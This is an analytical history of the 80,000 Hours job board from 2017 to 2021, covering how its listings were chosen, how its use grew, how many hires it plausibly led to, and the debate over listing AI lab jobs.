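# The 80,000 Hours job board, 2017 to 2021

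## What 80,000 Hours was and how its job board began in 2017

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find the ways to do the most good with a given amount of time or money, and then act on what they find. Much of its early effort went into charitable giving, and by May 2017 more than 2,150 people had pledged a tenth of their income to charities they thought effective. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that dates from 2011, applied the same idea to careers. It gives free advice to people who want their work to do good. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years, according to Tufts University's *80,000 Hours Job Board*.

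80,000 Hours was still a small organisation in 2017, with seven full-time staff and about nine freelancers. It had just moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and expected to spend about $767,000 that year, up from $406,000 in 2016. Half of the money it raised came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that chooses its grants using effective altruist principles. These figures come from 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), the fullest account of the year. Benjamin Todd, who ran the organisation, announced and summarised the review on 27 December in *80,000 Hours annual review released* (2017), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The review is a self-assessment that includes a fundraising target, though it also lists the organisation's mistakes at some length.

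The big change in 2017 was in whom the staff were trying to reach. In 2016 they had concentrated on an online career guide for newcomers. They had aimed for 50 reported career changes a month by October 2016, and 80,000 Hours (2016) counted over 200 in that month. But most of these were small, and the number of large changes had grown much more slowly. Staff concluded that the bottleneck was in getting already engaged readers into particular jobs. They called this "upgrading". In February 2017 they stopped giving workshops and put two people full time on one-on-one advice, which they called coaching until 2018 and advising after that.

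80,000 Hours ended its article on the risks of AI with an offer to help readers who wanted to work on AI safety. About 3,000 people a month viewed the article, and one or two of them each month turned out to be excellent candidates for coaching. An hour spent on such a person seemed to produce more than an hour spent on a workshop, which persuaded the organisation of the value of coaching. By early May it had coached 30 people in two weeks, with a special focus on AI, where it thought the largest gaps in talent were.

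Coaches needed careers to steer people towards, and 80,000 Hours wrote its first explicit list of priority paths in 2017: types of career that it most wanted suitable readers to enter and that people usually overlook. Staff based the list on a survey of leaders in the movement, their own view of what was holding back work on the most pressing problems, and where they thought they could most easily help people get in. The list included AI policy and strategy, biological risk, expertise on China and the psychology of decision-making. Technical AI safety, meaning research into how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, was the largest focus of the year because staff thought it was the most urgent area where they could contribute. By December they counted more than 15 graduate students who were aiming to do such research because of 80,000 Hours.

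The new emphasis partly conflicted with some of the older advice. The career guide had told readers to build career capital early on, meaning skills, contacts and credentials that would help them have an impact later. Some readers took this as a reason to go into management consulting or software engineering. 80,000 Hours listed this misunderstanding among its problems for 2017 and accepted part of the blame, since it had ranked consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of its careers page. By then it thought that most people focused on its top problems should enter a priority path directly, or perhaps go to graduate school. It considered experience in a field such as AI safety to be career capital too, and usually more useful than general professional polish. If that is right, it makes sense to publish a list of specific openings in those fields.

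### How staff counted success

The organisation's main measure was the plan change. Staff counted one when somebody told them that they had switched career plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Since October 2015 staff had also rated each change by its expected impact, so that they could not hit their targets by counting many small ones. In 2017 the ratings were 0.1, 1 and 10. A change rated 10 was supposed to be worth about ten rated 1, and staff added up the ratings to get a score in points. At the end of the year they split the top rating into 10, 100 and 1,000 because they had decided that it covered changes of very different sizes.

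The rating was meant to measure only the extra good that 80,000 Hours had caused. Someone who would probably have made the same move anyway, or would have made it two years later, counted for less. In its review of the following year, 80,000 Hours (2019) put this discount at anywhere from under 20% to over 80%, depending on the case.

A typical rated-10 change in 2017 involved someone in their early or mid twenties who had a quantitative degree and had come across effective altruism but taken no active part in it. They read the organisation's articles on AI safety, applied for coaching, received a reading list and some introductions to researchers, and started graduate study in the field.

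The 2018 review's example of a change rated 100 is Cullen, a Harvard law student who had been considering environmental law, prison law, or a corporate career with large donations. In 2017 a coach, Peter McIntyre, suggested AI policy and introduced Cullen to several people working on it. Cullen then got an internship, and later a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. Both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought this was quite unlikely to have happened otherwise.

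Staff cared so much about the upper classes of change because of their own estimates of what each kind was worth. They tried to price each kind in "donor dollars", meaning the sum that their donors could have given to the next best cause with equally good results. The table shows the estimates from November 2017. The typical changes come from the appendix to the 2018 review, where 80,000 Hours described each class.

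| Rating | Typical change | Number recorded | Estimated value of each | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging a tenth of one's income to charity | 1,498 | $7,000 | $10.5 million |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with AI safety in view | 89 | $100,000 | $8.9 million |
| 100 | Taking a management post at an effective altruist nonprofit | 9 | $1.6 million | $14.4 million |
| 1,000 | Like a rated-100 change, with roughly ten times the impact | 1 | $20 million | $20 million |

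By these figures, ten people accounted for nearly two thirds of everything the organisation had achieved. The figures are very uncertain. The value for the rated-1 class is an average over ten randomly chosen cases, and staff gave a range of $700,000 to $60 million for the single rated-1,000 case. Still, staff believed the figures and used them to decide how to spend their time. From June 2017 their only target was 40 new rated-10 changes in the year, and they had 50 by the end of November.

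### The first board

The job board was one of several experiments that staff tried alongside coaching. It was a page on the website that listed about ten especially promising vacancies at other organisations.

80,000 Hours gave no launch date for the job board in its review, but the movement's monthly newsletter narrows it down. The 6 April issue of the EA Newsletter (2017) had its own job list and directed readers to Facebook and LinkedIn groups for more, without mentioning a board. The 6 May issue had no job list and directed readers to the 80,000 Hours board instead. The board was therefore up by early May and probably appeared in the month before, although the newsletter's editors could have overlooked it in April. Staff were soon updating it. *80,000 Hours articles aimed at the EA community*, posted from the organisation's forum account on 20 June (80000_Hours, 2017), advertised a "June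 update".

The review does not name the first employers, but the April newsletter gives some idea of which jobs were circulating in the movement just before the board appeared. It listed openings at the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity evaluator GiveWell, Impossible Foods, OpenAI and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety group in Berkeley. The newsletter's editors chose these openings, and it is unclear how many of them 80,000 Hours would have picked.

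By December 2017 the board had received over 70,000 views. This is consistent with the totals 80,000 Hours published a year later, in which all-time views exceed 2018 views by about 74,000. The board was also bringing in several coaching applications each week. But staff knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it, so they did not plan to put more resources into it.

Another experiment that year, headhunting, looked much better. McIntyre spent three weeks searching for candidates for specific top jobs, which led to two placements and seven trials with employers. This beat the staff's expectations, and they planned to do more headhunting.

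### Was the verdict fair?

The headhunting experiment recorded two placements and the job board none, but placements through the board were harder to detect. A headhunter puts names forward and hears what becomes of them, whereas a reader who clicks on a listing applies elsewhere and may never tell anyone where they saw the advert. 80,000 Hours learned of career changes mainly by asking the people it had coached and through surveys on its website. In 2017, only 6,680 people, or 0.43% of traffic, filled in one of those surveys.

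80,000 Hours estimated in the same review that about two years passed, on average, between a person first using the website and reporting a rated-10 change. Part of that was the time people needed to change their minds, and part was the time staff needed to find out. When the count closed in November, the board had been running for perhaps seven or eight months. Anyone who discovered 80,000 Hours through a listing in May 2017 and took the average time would have appeared in the figures in 2019.

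This point is good but easy to overstate, because the two-year clock starts at first contact with the website and not at first sight of the board. Plenty of people who saw the board in its first months had been reading for years. Someone already convinced, already qualified and looking for work could have spotted a vacancy in May and started the job by September. If the board was going to produce quick results, it would have been with readers like these, and staff had heard from none of them. They later tabulated what 42 people with rated-10 changes in 2017 considered the most important cause. Sixteen named the organisation's online research and 14 named coaching. Nobody named the board. (The question allows only one top cause, so a listing that merely helped would not show up.)

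By November, staff had heard of no job moves caused by the board. This is decent evidence against a large early effect, but rather weak evidence against a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that staff would have heard of about one in five of the job moves the board caused. If it had caused five, there would still be about a one in three chance that they heard of none. If it had caused twenty, the chance would be about one in a hundred. Even a small effect could matter a great deal on the organisation's own scale, since it valued a single rated-100 change at $1.6 million.

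The board also faced a stricter test than coaching did, since staff looked for people who had switched jobs because of it. But they estimated that 30% of the year's rated-10 changes came from people who had changed their plans without yet passing a major milestone. Most of these people had applied to a graduate programme and were waiting for an offer. A reader who saw a listing at an AI safety group and decided to retrain for AI safety work would not have counted as having switched jobs.

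The review contains some evidence that telling people about vacancies works. Nine of the year's rated-10 changes were people working at effective altruist organisations. Three of the nine were already fairly involved in the movement, and 80,000 Hours told them about a job that might suit them, which they then got. The review does not credit the board with any of these changes, but a job board also tells people about suitable openings, without a person choosing whom to tell.

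The board's only measurable output was coaching applications. In September 2017 the organisation received 225 applications, coached 41 people, and expected about eight rated-10 changes from them within 18 months, or one for every 28 applications. If "several" applications a week means four, and the board's applicants were typical, the board was bringing in enough applicants for one rated-10 change every seven weeks. Some of them would have applied anyway. A more serious problem is that coaching was already full. In November the backlog passed six weeks and staff had to close applications for a time, so another four a week were of little use to them at the time.

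The headhunting result looked somewhat weaker by December 2018. Staff had by then done about five months of headhunting, and 80,000 Hours attributed only one or two plan changes to it. The 2017 comparison had counted vacancies filled, not careers changed for the better. Staff estimated that the early headhunting had produced about 0.5 points per hour of work, compared with 0.7 for the people they had coached in the second half of 2017. They warned that the samples were tiny and that they could not cleanly separate the programmes' effects, but they still thought headhunting might prove better than coaching.

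The December decision was still reasonable. Staff had seen almost no large plan changes without some personal contact, either with them or with others in the movement, so they had reason to doubt that a web page could produce such changes alone. It made sense for a team of seven to back the experiment that had visibly placed somebody. They had grounds to leave the board as it was while they waited to hear more, and they roughly did so until a redesign in 2018 took it from about 20 vacancies to over 100 and the first reports of people hired through it came in.

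## How the board chose roles and grew, 2018 to 2021

For some months after the December 2017 decision, the board's audience stayed about the same size. In the second half of 2018, 80,000 Hours announced the redesign and reported that traffic had doubled since the first half of the year. This fits its count of 161,774 page views for all of 2018. If the second half of the year had twice the traffic of the first, the board drew about 9,000 views a month before the redesign, much the same as in 2017, and about 18,000 a month after it.

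By December the board was getting over 20,000 views a month and was the fifth most viewed page on the site. Staff updated it every two weeks and added more than 50 new vacancies a month. The 8 January 2019 issue of the EA Newsletter put the total at 169 positions, 77 of them added in the previous month. Maria Gutierrez, who had done graphic design for the organisation for years, now managed the board half time. That was about 4% of the team's working time, not counting time spent building the new version.

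The board took little work, which probably explains much of the change of mind. Over 3,800 people joined the waiting list for advising in 2018, and staff had time to advise only a little over 200. The organisation also had well under one full-time person writing articles. A page of vacancies needed little writing, and everyone on the waiting list could use it at once. Hearing that people had found jobs through the board gave staff a better reason to continue, and they included the board in their plan for improving the website in 2019.

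### From 20,000 listings to 1,000

In 2019 staff reviewed 20,000 job listings and posted 1,000 of them, or 5%. Todd gave these figures in an April 2020 forum post about what 80,000 Hours did and did not intend to provide. At that point one person worked mainly on the board.

80,000 Hours' *Open position*, an early 2022 advert for someone to run the board, has the best description of the process from around this time. By then, a staff member called the curator worked with an outsourced team each week to gather vacancies from hundreds of sources and select from them. They summarised the adverts, posted the summaries on the board and emailed an update to more than 100,000 newsletter subscribers. Users could click through from a summary to the employer's own advert. 80,000 Hours calls this a vacancy click, and it is the board's main measure of use.

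A role could qualify either by being among the most impactful jobs that staff knew about or by helping someone build career capital for working on an important problem later. Many more jobs met the second criterion, and people later argued about some of the roles listed on that basis.

80,000 Hours describes the reviewing in more detail in a more recent FAQ for the board. Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, and they also hear about roles from experts, colleagues and the public. They normally spend less than a minute on the details if they already know the employer and the type of role. Otherwise, they take longer and sometimes ask an outside expert or a colleague who knows the field. In the early years, the public could not suggest vacancies, and staff did not yet have the language models that now help them summarise adverts.

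The one-minute reviews are probably not new, though. If one person working full time, for about 1,800 hours, had read all 20,000 listings in 2019, they would have had less than five and a half minutes for each. The same person also had to find the adverts, write up a thousand of them and publish the updates. If Gutierrez was still working half time, he had under three minutes per listing. Nobody could have looked deeply into most of these jobs at that speed, so staff must have relied heavily on what they already thought of the employer and the kind of work.

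It is also hard to tell how selective a 5% acceptance rate was without knowing which listings made up the 20,000. A large employer's vacancy page might have a hundred openings of which two are relevant, and rejecting the other 98 is easy. But if staff mostly looked at organisations they had already judged promising, the average listing they rejected was a better job than the average advert elsewhere.

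The number of new listings then rose quickly. Todd had expected between 1,000 and 3,000 in 2020. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours put the totals at 1,820 for 2020 and 3,212 for 2021. If staff had still been reviewing 20,000 listings in 2021, they would have accepted 16% of them. To keep the rate at 5%, they would have needed to review about 64,000. The outsourced team could plausibly have reviewed a much larger pool, but the standard may also have loosened.

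### What the board covered and what it missed

Staff put most of their effort to find vacancies into the problems that 80,000 Hours considered most pressing. Its April 2020 post listed these as AI, biological risks, nuclear security, extreme climate risks, better decision-making in institutions, research into global priorities, and building the effective altruism movement. Staff spent about 20% of their time on the board on other problems. They listed a significant number of jobs in global health and in ending factory farming, and hoped to add more in biosecurity and climate change that year.

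The 20% is a share of staff time, not listings. A big global health charity can have dozens of openings on one page, while a new AI safety group may have one, so the mix of listings users saw could have been quite different from the split of staff time.

The board was one of the few parts of 80,000 Hours still adding material for people who wanted to work on global health or animal welfare. Staff did not plan to write new detailed articles on either subject. Neither field was among the priority paths, and nearly all advising went to people with at least a 5% chance of succeeding in a priority path or something close to it.

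A former community organiser, posting as weeatquince, replied that they found the organisation's focus on the long-term future disappointing. They had met people who drifted away from effective altruism because of it, and someone who had pretended to be very interested in AI to get career coaching. They were glad that a fifth of the job board and the podcast covered other areas, and wanted more. Todd answered that the organisation had only about 14 staff for six priority areas, and already struggled to keep its advice and job listings in those areas up to date. Todd would have preferred career advice on global poverty and animal welfare to come from people who prioritise each area.

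Todd's point about capacity applies more strongly to advising than to the board. Advising took three or four hours per person, while a listing from a familiar employer took very little time. But staff also had to know a field well enough to pick its best jobs, which a specialist group could plausibly do better.

Language also limited the board, since staff could do little to cover jobs in countries where English is not the main language. China was a partial exception, because becoming a specialist on China was one of the priority paths. 80,000 Hours encouraged effective altruism groups elsewhere to start their own job lists.

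Readers could not fill the gaps by sending in vacancies either. When a forum user asked how to suggest one around the start of 2021, the board's manager, posting as Maria, replied that 80,000 Hours asked people not to contact it about particular vacancies, and recommended a Facebook group for jobs in effective altruism. She acknowledged that this could be frustrating or seem inefficient, but said the compromise kept the cost of the board at a level the organisation thought worthwhile.

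This is a reasonable argument, although reading the suggestions can't have been the main burden. Ten a week would have added about 500 listings a year to the 20,000 staff were already reviewing, or less than 3%. Answering employers who wanted to know why their job was missing might have taken much longer. The policy also made it harder for the board to find new employers, since an outsider's suggestion is one of the few ways to hear of one nobody on the team knows. 80,000 Hours later added a form for suggestions.

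The process favoured employers that staff already knew, which in the early years were disproportionately organisations within the effective altruism movement. These organisations had few openings, and many people in the movement were competing for them. In a December 2019 entry on its *Our mistakes* page, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had not made it clear enough that there were high-impact jobs elsewhere. It had written only one article making the point, and frustrated applicants were soon discussing the problem on the forum. Staff thought they should have written more short posts about it and talked about it on the podcast.

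By then, according to 80,000 Hours, the board had grown almost entirely through jobs outside effective altruist organisations. It could hardly have reached 1,000 listings a year any other way. The criticism therefore applies better to the organisation's articles and advice than to the board of 2019.

Some of the bias towards familiar employers remained. In the later FAQ, 80,000 Hours warns that the board may under-represent new organisations its staff have not heard of, problems they know less about, and large organisations with too many openings to sift. It asks readers to treat a listing as a good sign about a job, but to draw no conclusion from a job's absence.

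### How much use grew

80,000 Hours covered 2021 and 2022 in a single report, *80,000 Hours two-year review* (80000_Hours, 2023). Brenton Mayer, who was then running the organisation, said in the comments that this had saved hundreds of hours of staff time. Because there was no separate review for 2021, the early figures for that year come from the advert for a Head of Job Board, which was written to attract applicants. The yearly totals in the table come from the review of 2023 to mid-2025, and both sets of figures are the organisation's own counts.

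| Period | Audience | New vacancies | Vacancy clicks | Rise in clicks on the year before | Clicks per new vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, whole year | 161,774 page views | — | — | — | — |
| Late 2018 | Over 20,000 page views a month | Over 50 a month | Over 5,000 a month | — | About 100 |
| 2019 | — | About 1,000 | About 111,000 (inferred) | — | About 110 |
| 2020 | — | 1,820 | 146,532 | 32% | 81 |
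| 2021 | Over 180,000 users | 3,212 | 221,906 | 51% | 69 |

Clicks rose 32% in 2020 and a further 51% in 2021, so they roughly doubled in two years. Dividing the 2020 total by 1.32 gives an estimate of about 111,000 clicks for 2019, or 9,250 a month. That monthly average is nearly double the late 2018 figure of a little over 5,000.

The yearly total for 2021 works out at about 18,500 clicks through to employers a month. In the advert, 80,000 Hours gave the figure as over 10,000 a month, which was either a very cautious minimum or an older count. If 10,000 had been the average for 2021, the average for 2019 would have been about 5,000, and the board would barely have grown since late 2018. The later totals reproduce the 51% rise exactly. The comparison with 2018 is less reliable, because 80,000 Hours notes that some of its figures differ from those in earlier reviews after changes in how it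 tracked them.

Between 2019 and 2021, the number of new vacancies listed each year rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,200, while clicks only doubled, so the average fell from about 110 clicks per vacancy to 69. Much of the growth in clicks may have come from listing more jobs. The extra listings could still be useful, because the right person for an unusual job may be among the 20 people who look at it, and more clicks on a popular job don't help someone who needs a post in biosecurity.

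Interest in the board grew too, or at least the board did better than the rest of the website. In 2021, clicks on vacancies rose by half, while visits to the site fell by 18%, from about 3.5 million to 2.8 million, partly because articles about Covid-19 had brought in many readers in 2020. The board was also introducing people to the organisation's other work. About 3% of visits to the site began on the board in 2018, and by early 2022 more people arrived through the board than through any other page except the homepage.

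Users spent about 670 hours a month on the board, more than on any other single page. The 180,000 users averaged less than three minutes each over the whole year, and a little over one click. Presumably a smaller group of serious job seekers came back often and accounted for much of the time, while most people looked briefly and left.

80,000 Hours decided in early 2022 to invest considerably more in the board. It advertised for a Head of Job Board, based in London, with a salary of about £72,000 a year for someone with five years of relevant experience. The head would set the policy on which jobs to list, manage the curator and hire more staff as needed. 80,000 Hours hoped that within a few years millions of people a year would use the board to find work.

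In 2024 the board published 5,498 vacancies and got 961,519 clicks, more than four times as many as in 2021. Even so, 80,000 Hours had more than halved the staff time the board needed over two years, partly through automation. In 2025 the organisation shifted its main effort to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and the board began to give jobs in that field more prominence and spend somewhat less time on other fields. 80,000 Hours narrowed the board further towards AI in July 2026. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager apologised to organisations the board had supported for years and referred them to other job boards.

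## How much hiring the board led to

In 2021, users clicked through from the board to an employer's advert about 18,500 times a month. Most of those clicks can't have led to a hire. Many people presumably close the advert without applying, most applicants get rejected, and some who get the job would have heard about it anyway from a friend or the employer's website. So the number of clicks alone doesn't show whether the board became a main source of recruits for organisations in AI safety, AI policy and effective altruism.

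80,000 Hours says on its page for donors that top organisations working to reduce global catastrophic risks regularly call it their best source of referrals. That claim covers its advisers and headhunters as well as the board, and the page exists to raise money. A 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offers some outside support. It asked what had influenced people's careers, and 80,000 Hours came second among the factors it asked about. But Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of 80,000 Hours, and the survey result doesn't separate out the board either.

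### The first reported hires

The earliest evidence on the board itself dates from December 2018. By then, several organisations had told staff that it accounted for a significant fraction of their applicants, though 80,000 Hours did not name them or say how large the fractions were. Staff had also heard from people who had used the board to find jobs at Google's AI lab DeepMind, the Center for the Governance of AI and Open Philanthropy.

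These reports mattered to staff because almost every large career change until then had involved personal contact, which they had little time to offer. A reader who already knew what work they wanted might find a vacancy on the board, apply and start the job without taking up staff time. 80,000 Hours therefore wrote that the placements could mean it was able, for the first time, to cause changes rated 10 or higher with online content alone.

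The word "could" was right, because a hire shows this only if the person had no important personal contact with the movement and was unlikely to have found the vacancy elsewhere. The second condition is doubtful for Open Philanthropy, whose openings were well known among committed effective altruists. Two people who later published logs of their 2018 job searches had applied to be research analysts there. A particular opening at DeepMind might have been easier to miss.

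### What people said had changed their plans

In 2018, 80,000 Hours again asked people with highly rated plan changes what had mattered most. This time one person named the board.

| Most important cause | Rated-10 changes, 2017 | Rated-10 changes, 2018 | Rated-100 changes, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online research | 16 | 21 | 2 |
| Advising | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| Talking to someone in the community | 6 | 2 | 4 |
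| Talking informally to staff | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| An event | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision-making tool on the website | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Job board | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 42 | 39 | 13 |

These samples are small. Even if the board had been the main cause of one in ten rated-10 changes, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing one or none among 39. A sample of 13 people rules out even less. The board had also hardly had time to produce a rated-100 change, since staff recorded those about three years, on average, after someone joined the newsletter.

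The question also favors articles over listings. Suppose someone reads about AI policy for three years, decides to work in it, and then finds a job on the board. They would probably name the articles as the top cause, and rightly, because without them they would not have been looking. The listing might also have been necessary, but the table includes only the top cause.

Advising had another advantage in these figures, because staff followed up with the people they advised but relied on surveys to find everyone else. Survey responses fell by about 40% in 2018, to 3,909, partly because staff had removed several prominent appeals from the website. That made staff even less likely to hear about someone who used the board but never spoke to an adviser.

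Even so, 21 to 1 is a big gap, and changes that came from a listing alone must have been rare among those staff knew about. The later totals don't suggest a surge that staff missed, either. In its summary of 2020, 80,000 Hours reported that it had probably produced fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, even though the board was much bigger by then. Its leading explanation was that rapid audience growth had given 2017 a one-off boost.

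A plan change is different from a hire, though. An AI policy researcher who moves between think tanks through the board may not have changed their plans, but the second think tank has still filled a post. The board could therefore be useful to employers and barely appear in the table.

### Later counts of hires

80,000 Hours has published no count of hires for 2017, when staff knew of no clear case of the board leading to one. It has tracked placements by year and employer since 2018. In March 2023, a reader commenting on its two-year review asked how many people had got jobs through its work. Brenton Mayer replied with a link to a list of known job board placements, which he called "concrete and incomplete".

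80,000 Hours put the 2024 total at 142 people, counting volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. It thinks the true number of placements may be up to three times as high, because people report late or never.

The board published 5,498 vacancies that year. If each of the 142 people took a separate one, they filled 2.6% of them. Tripling the count raises the share to just under 8%. So the typical vacancy on the board went to somebody who found it elsewhere, or went unfilled. The board could still have played a large role at particular employers. For example, a small AI safety group could have found half its staff through the board while a government department with a hundred listings found none. On its donor page, 80,000 Hours mentions hires at the Center for the Governance of AI, the AI safety groups Redwood and METR, and the AI labs DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't say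 there what share of each employer's recruits they made up.

The 2024 figures also allow a rough estimate of how many placements the earlier clicks led to. Staff knew of about one placement per 6,800 clicks. At the late 2018 rate of 5,000 clicks a month, that ratio would mean four or five known placements in half a year, which fits the "several" that staff reported at the time. For 2021, it would mean about 33 known placements, or 100 after tripling.

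The job board run by Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work in animal protection, suggests a somewhat higher rate. *Program 1 achievements* (2022) reports about 14,000 clicks between August 2021 and April 2022, and eight people known to have found roles from 2021 to mid-2022. Because the two periods differ, the rate could be anywhere from one known hire per 1,750 clicks to one per 3,500, depending on how many clicks fell outside the nine months. The same rate would have given the 80,000 Hours board between about 60 and 130 known hires in 2021. Like 80,000 Hours, Animal Advocacy Careers suspected that the true number of hires was higher.

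I would not lean on any of these estimates very hard, since the mix of jobs and users kept changing.

 They do agree on the scale, which is dozens of hires in 2021 and perhaps a hundred or more, from about 222,000 clicks.

### Other ways people found these jobs

Advising reached far fewer people than the board, with 284 calls in 2020 and 831 in 2021. But advising was the main cause of 12 rated-10 changes in 2018, compared with one for the board, so a conversation with an adviser was worth much more than a visit to the board. The board's advantage was that one half-time manager could serve everyone who used it.

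Headhunting put staff in direct contact with the employer. In late 2018 Peter McIntyre helped the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, look for a Head of Research Operations. He found several promising candidates, one of whom got the job. 80,000 Hours paused headhunting in January 2021 because early data suggested that it was less cost-effective than advising, and restarted it in 2023. By mid-2025, it had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference. The board's 142 placements in 2024 were counted whether or not the board had made a difference, and some of those people would surely have found their jobs without it.

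Personal contact could also reach people who weren't looking for a job and might not have seen a listing on the board. Habiba Islam had followed effective altruism passively for five years while training as a barrister and working as a consultant. In 2018, 80,000 Hours and one of its founders, Will MacAskill, separately encouraged her to apply for a senior administrative post at two Oxford institutes, and she got it.

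The Effective Altruism Foundation, then based in Berlin, gave a rare employer's account of recruitment after hiring for two posts around this time. It received 66 applications. The best sources of promising candidates were its own contacts, those of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and the movement's online community. Staff had to persuade two of the four people who reached the final trial to apply. This was one small hiring round, but it suggests that personal encouragement brought in candidates whom an advert alone would have missed.

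CEA runs the movement's newsletter and its main conferences, EA Global. About 12,000 people a month read the newsletter in 2019, and about 2,500 of them followed at least one link. CEA reported that the newsletter sent substantial traffic to job listings and had caused some career changes that seemed unlikely to have happened otherwise. The job board got perhaps 9,000 clicks a month that year, all on vacancies. The conferences seem to have influenced careers more than the newsletter did. When 80,000 Hours asked users in 2022 which CEA programme had influenced their careers most, 48% chose EA Global and 8% chose the newsletter, though the sample was small. The EA jobs Facebook group is harder to compare because there seems to be no count of the hires it led to.

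### Did employers need more applicants?

In early 2019 a medical graduate writing under a pseudonym started a long debate on the Effective Altruism Forum with *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The author had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers. In a year they had applied for 20 positions, all in movement building, grantmaking or work on the long-term future. They withdrew from three and received no offers. They spent about 300 hours on the applications and were paid for some of that time in only four cases.

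The author had understood the movement to be desperately short of talented people, and felt that the rejections meant "capable people. Not you." They knew several others with similar records who had also received only rejections. Another applicant replied with a log showing at least 101 hours spent on specific applications in 2018 and three offers, including a place on the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The author had spent 50 hours applying to the same programme and been turned down.

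80,000 Hours was partly responsible for the confusion. It had written about "talent gaps", which readers could take to mean that employers would welcome almost any able person. In November 2018, before the debate began, it published a clarification suggesting that people talk about shortages of specific skills instead. It also concluded that it had relied too much on a survey in which the movement's leaders put very high values on their recent hires. It had given too little thought to how much senior staff time it takes to recruit and manage new people.

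The Effective Altruism Foundation's staff spent about 400 hours on its hiring round, or six for every application, and made two job offers and one offer of a longer trial. They found that the median candidate was a worse fit than they had expected, and that the best candidates were a better fit. Another twenty typical applicants would have added work for little benefit, but one more outstanding applicant might have been very valuable.

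The Global Priorities Institute job that McIntyre helped to fill illustrates the same difficulty. The pseudonymous author had applied for a job there with the same title and reached the last of four stages, including a trial in person. If it was the same vacancy, the institute already had at least one other serious candidate, and the value of the headhunting depended on how much better the successful one was. Similarly, when an employer hires someone who would never have seen the vacancy without the board, it gains only the difference between that person and the next best applicant. That difference could be very large for a specialist research post and close to nothing for a job with several strong finalists.

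## AI lab jobs on the board and what a listing meant

One of the first people to report finding work through the board went to DeepMind, so staff were listing jobs at AI labs by 2018. There appears to be no published figure for the share of listings at labs from 2017 to 2021, either overall or for any single year.

In a forum comment, probably from around 2020, Brenton Mayer reported 161 roles under the board's AI policy filter, which is the nearest thing to a count of AI lab jobs. Mayer didn't give a total for the whole board, and AI policy jobs can be in governments or think tanks as well as labs, so we can learn little about lab jobs from this count. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) charts AI listings by type of employer, but the charts start in 2023 and group labs with all other companies.

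Outsiders could perhaps have calculated AI labs' share of listings for part of 2021. By August 2022, 80,000 Hours had opened up its listings data. *An Airtable view for 80k's job board* announced a page of software jobs that forum users had built from that data. The page hid listings more than 12 months old by default, but users could turn that filter off, which suggests the data went back further. Nobody seems to have used the data to count lab jobs.

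In about 2022, someone compiling a list of software jobs for the forum checked 11 OpenAI openings against the board and found two of them there, which is a little evidence of how selective staff were with that lab. Both were for research engineers, one of them senior. The nine missing jobs included a product manager, a visual designer and an engineer for the company's "monetization platform".

### What a lab job could involve

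80,000 Hours has ranked catastrophic risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. AI labs employ people to reduce those risks, but they also build the systems that 80,000 Hours is worried about, so two jobs at the same lab could have opposite effects on the risks.

Safety researchers look for ways to keep advanced models doing what people intend, or test them for dangerous abilities. Policy staff study how governments should handle AI, and may lobby them on the company's behalf. Security staff try to stop anyone from stealing the models. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an outside analysis of three recent years of the board's AI safety listings, found that security skills seemed very important at labs. Operations staff recruit people and keep the organisation running. Many engineers and researchers do capabilities work, which means making the models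 more powerful.

Safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. An engineer who writes faster training code may help a safety team run its experiments, and colleagues may then use the same code to build a stronger model.

A job on a safety team could meet both of the board's criteria, direct impact and career capital. A lab job could also qualify on career capital alone. Suppose an engineer maintains the computers on which a lab trains its models. Her work does nothing for safety and may slightly speed up the next model, but she learns to run very large training jobs, meets researchers and gets a well-known employer on her CV. Three years later, a small safety group hires her because of that experience.

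The engineer is a made-up example, but 80,000 Hours did make this argument. In June 2023 Benjamin Hilton, one of its writers, argued that top labs were good places to build career capital because people there learn quickly and gain a respected credential and useful contacts. In February 2024 he wrote that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and called this the core reason for listing such jobs. It is less clear whether staff applied the same reasoning to labs in the board's first years.

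According to its FAQ, 80,000 Hours thinks it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm for the sake of a greater good. A less harmful job at a harmful organisation can be worth taking for its own impact, the skills, or the chance to improve the organisation. But 80,000 Hours thinks such a job should be significantly better than the person's other options, because working there could corrupt their values or signal support for the harmful work.

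These limits don't settle the engineer's case. One more person on the computing team probably speeds up a lab very little. But if the lab is racing towards something that could cause a catastrophe, even a small speedup may do serious harm, which her later safety work would have to make up for.

### Whether readers took the board as a picture of the best jobs

A forum user called Henry wrote a post, probably in 2020 or 2021, that treated the board as the skeleton of effective altruism. The image comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who approvingly quoted the idea that a state's budget is its skeleton, stripped of misleading ideologies. By analogy, specific vacancies would show what the movement really wants people to do. Henry later explained that they gave this view some credence, but that it was not entirely their own.

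Habryka, Aidan and Ben worried in comments that people would think the board was representative of the good opportunities in effective altruism. Brenton, replying for 80,000 Hours, shared much of the concern. He liked that the board showed people jobs at organisations without "effective altruism" in the name, and thought that having to list specific vacancies forced staff to be concrete. But he pointed out that it left out jobs that employers didn't advertise, many openings at very new organisations, and roles that people design for themselves, and that it gave too little prominence to graduate school. In his comment counting 161 AI policy roles, he added that none was for a congressional staffer, although 80,000 Hours considered that part of the same career path.

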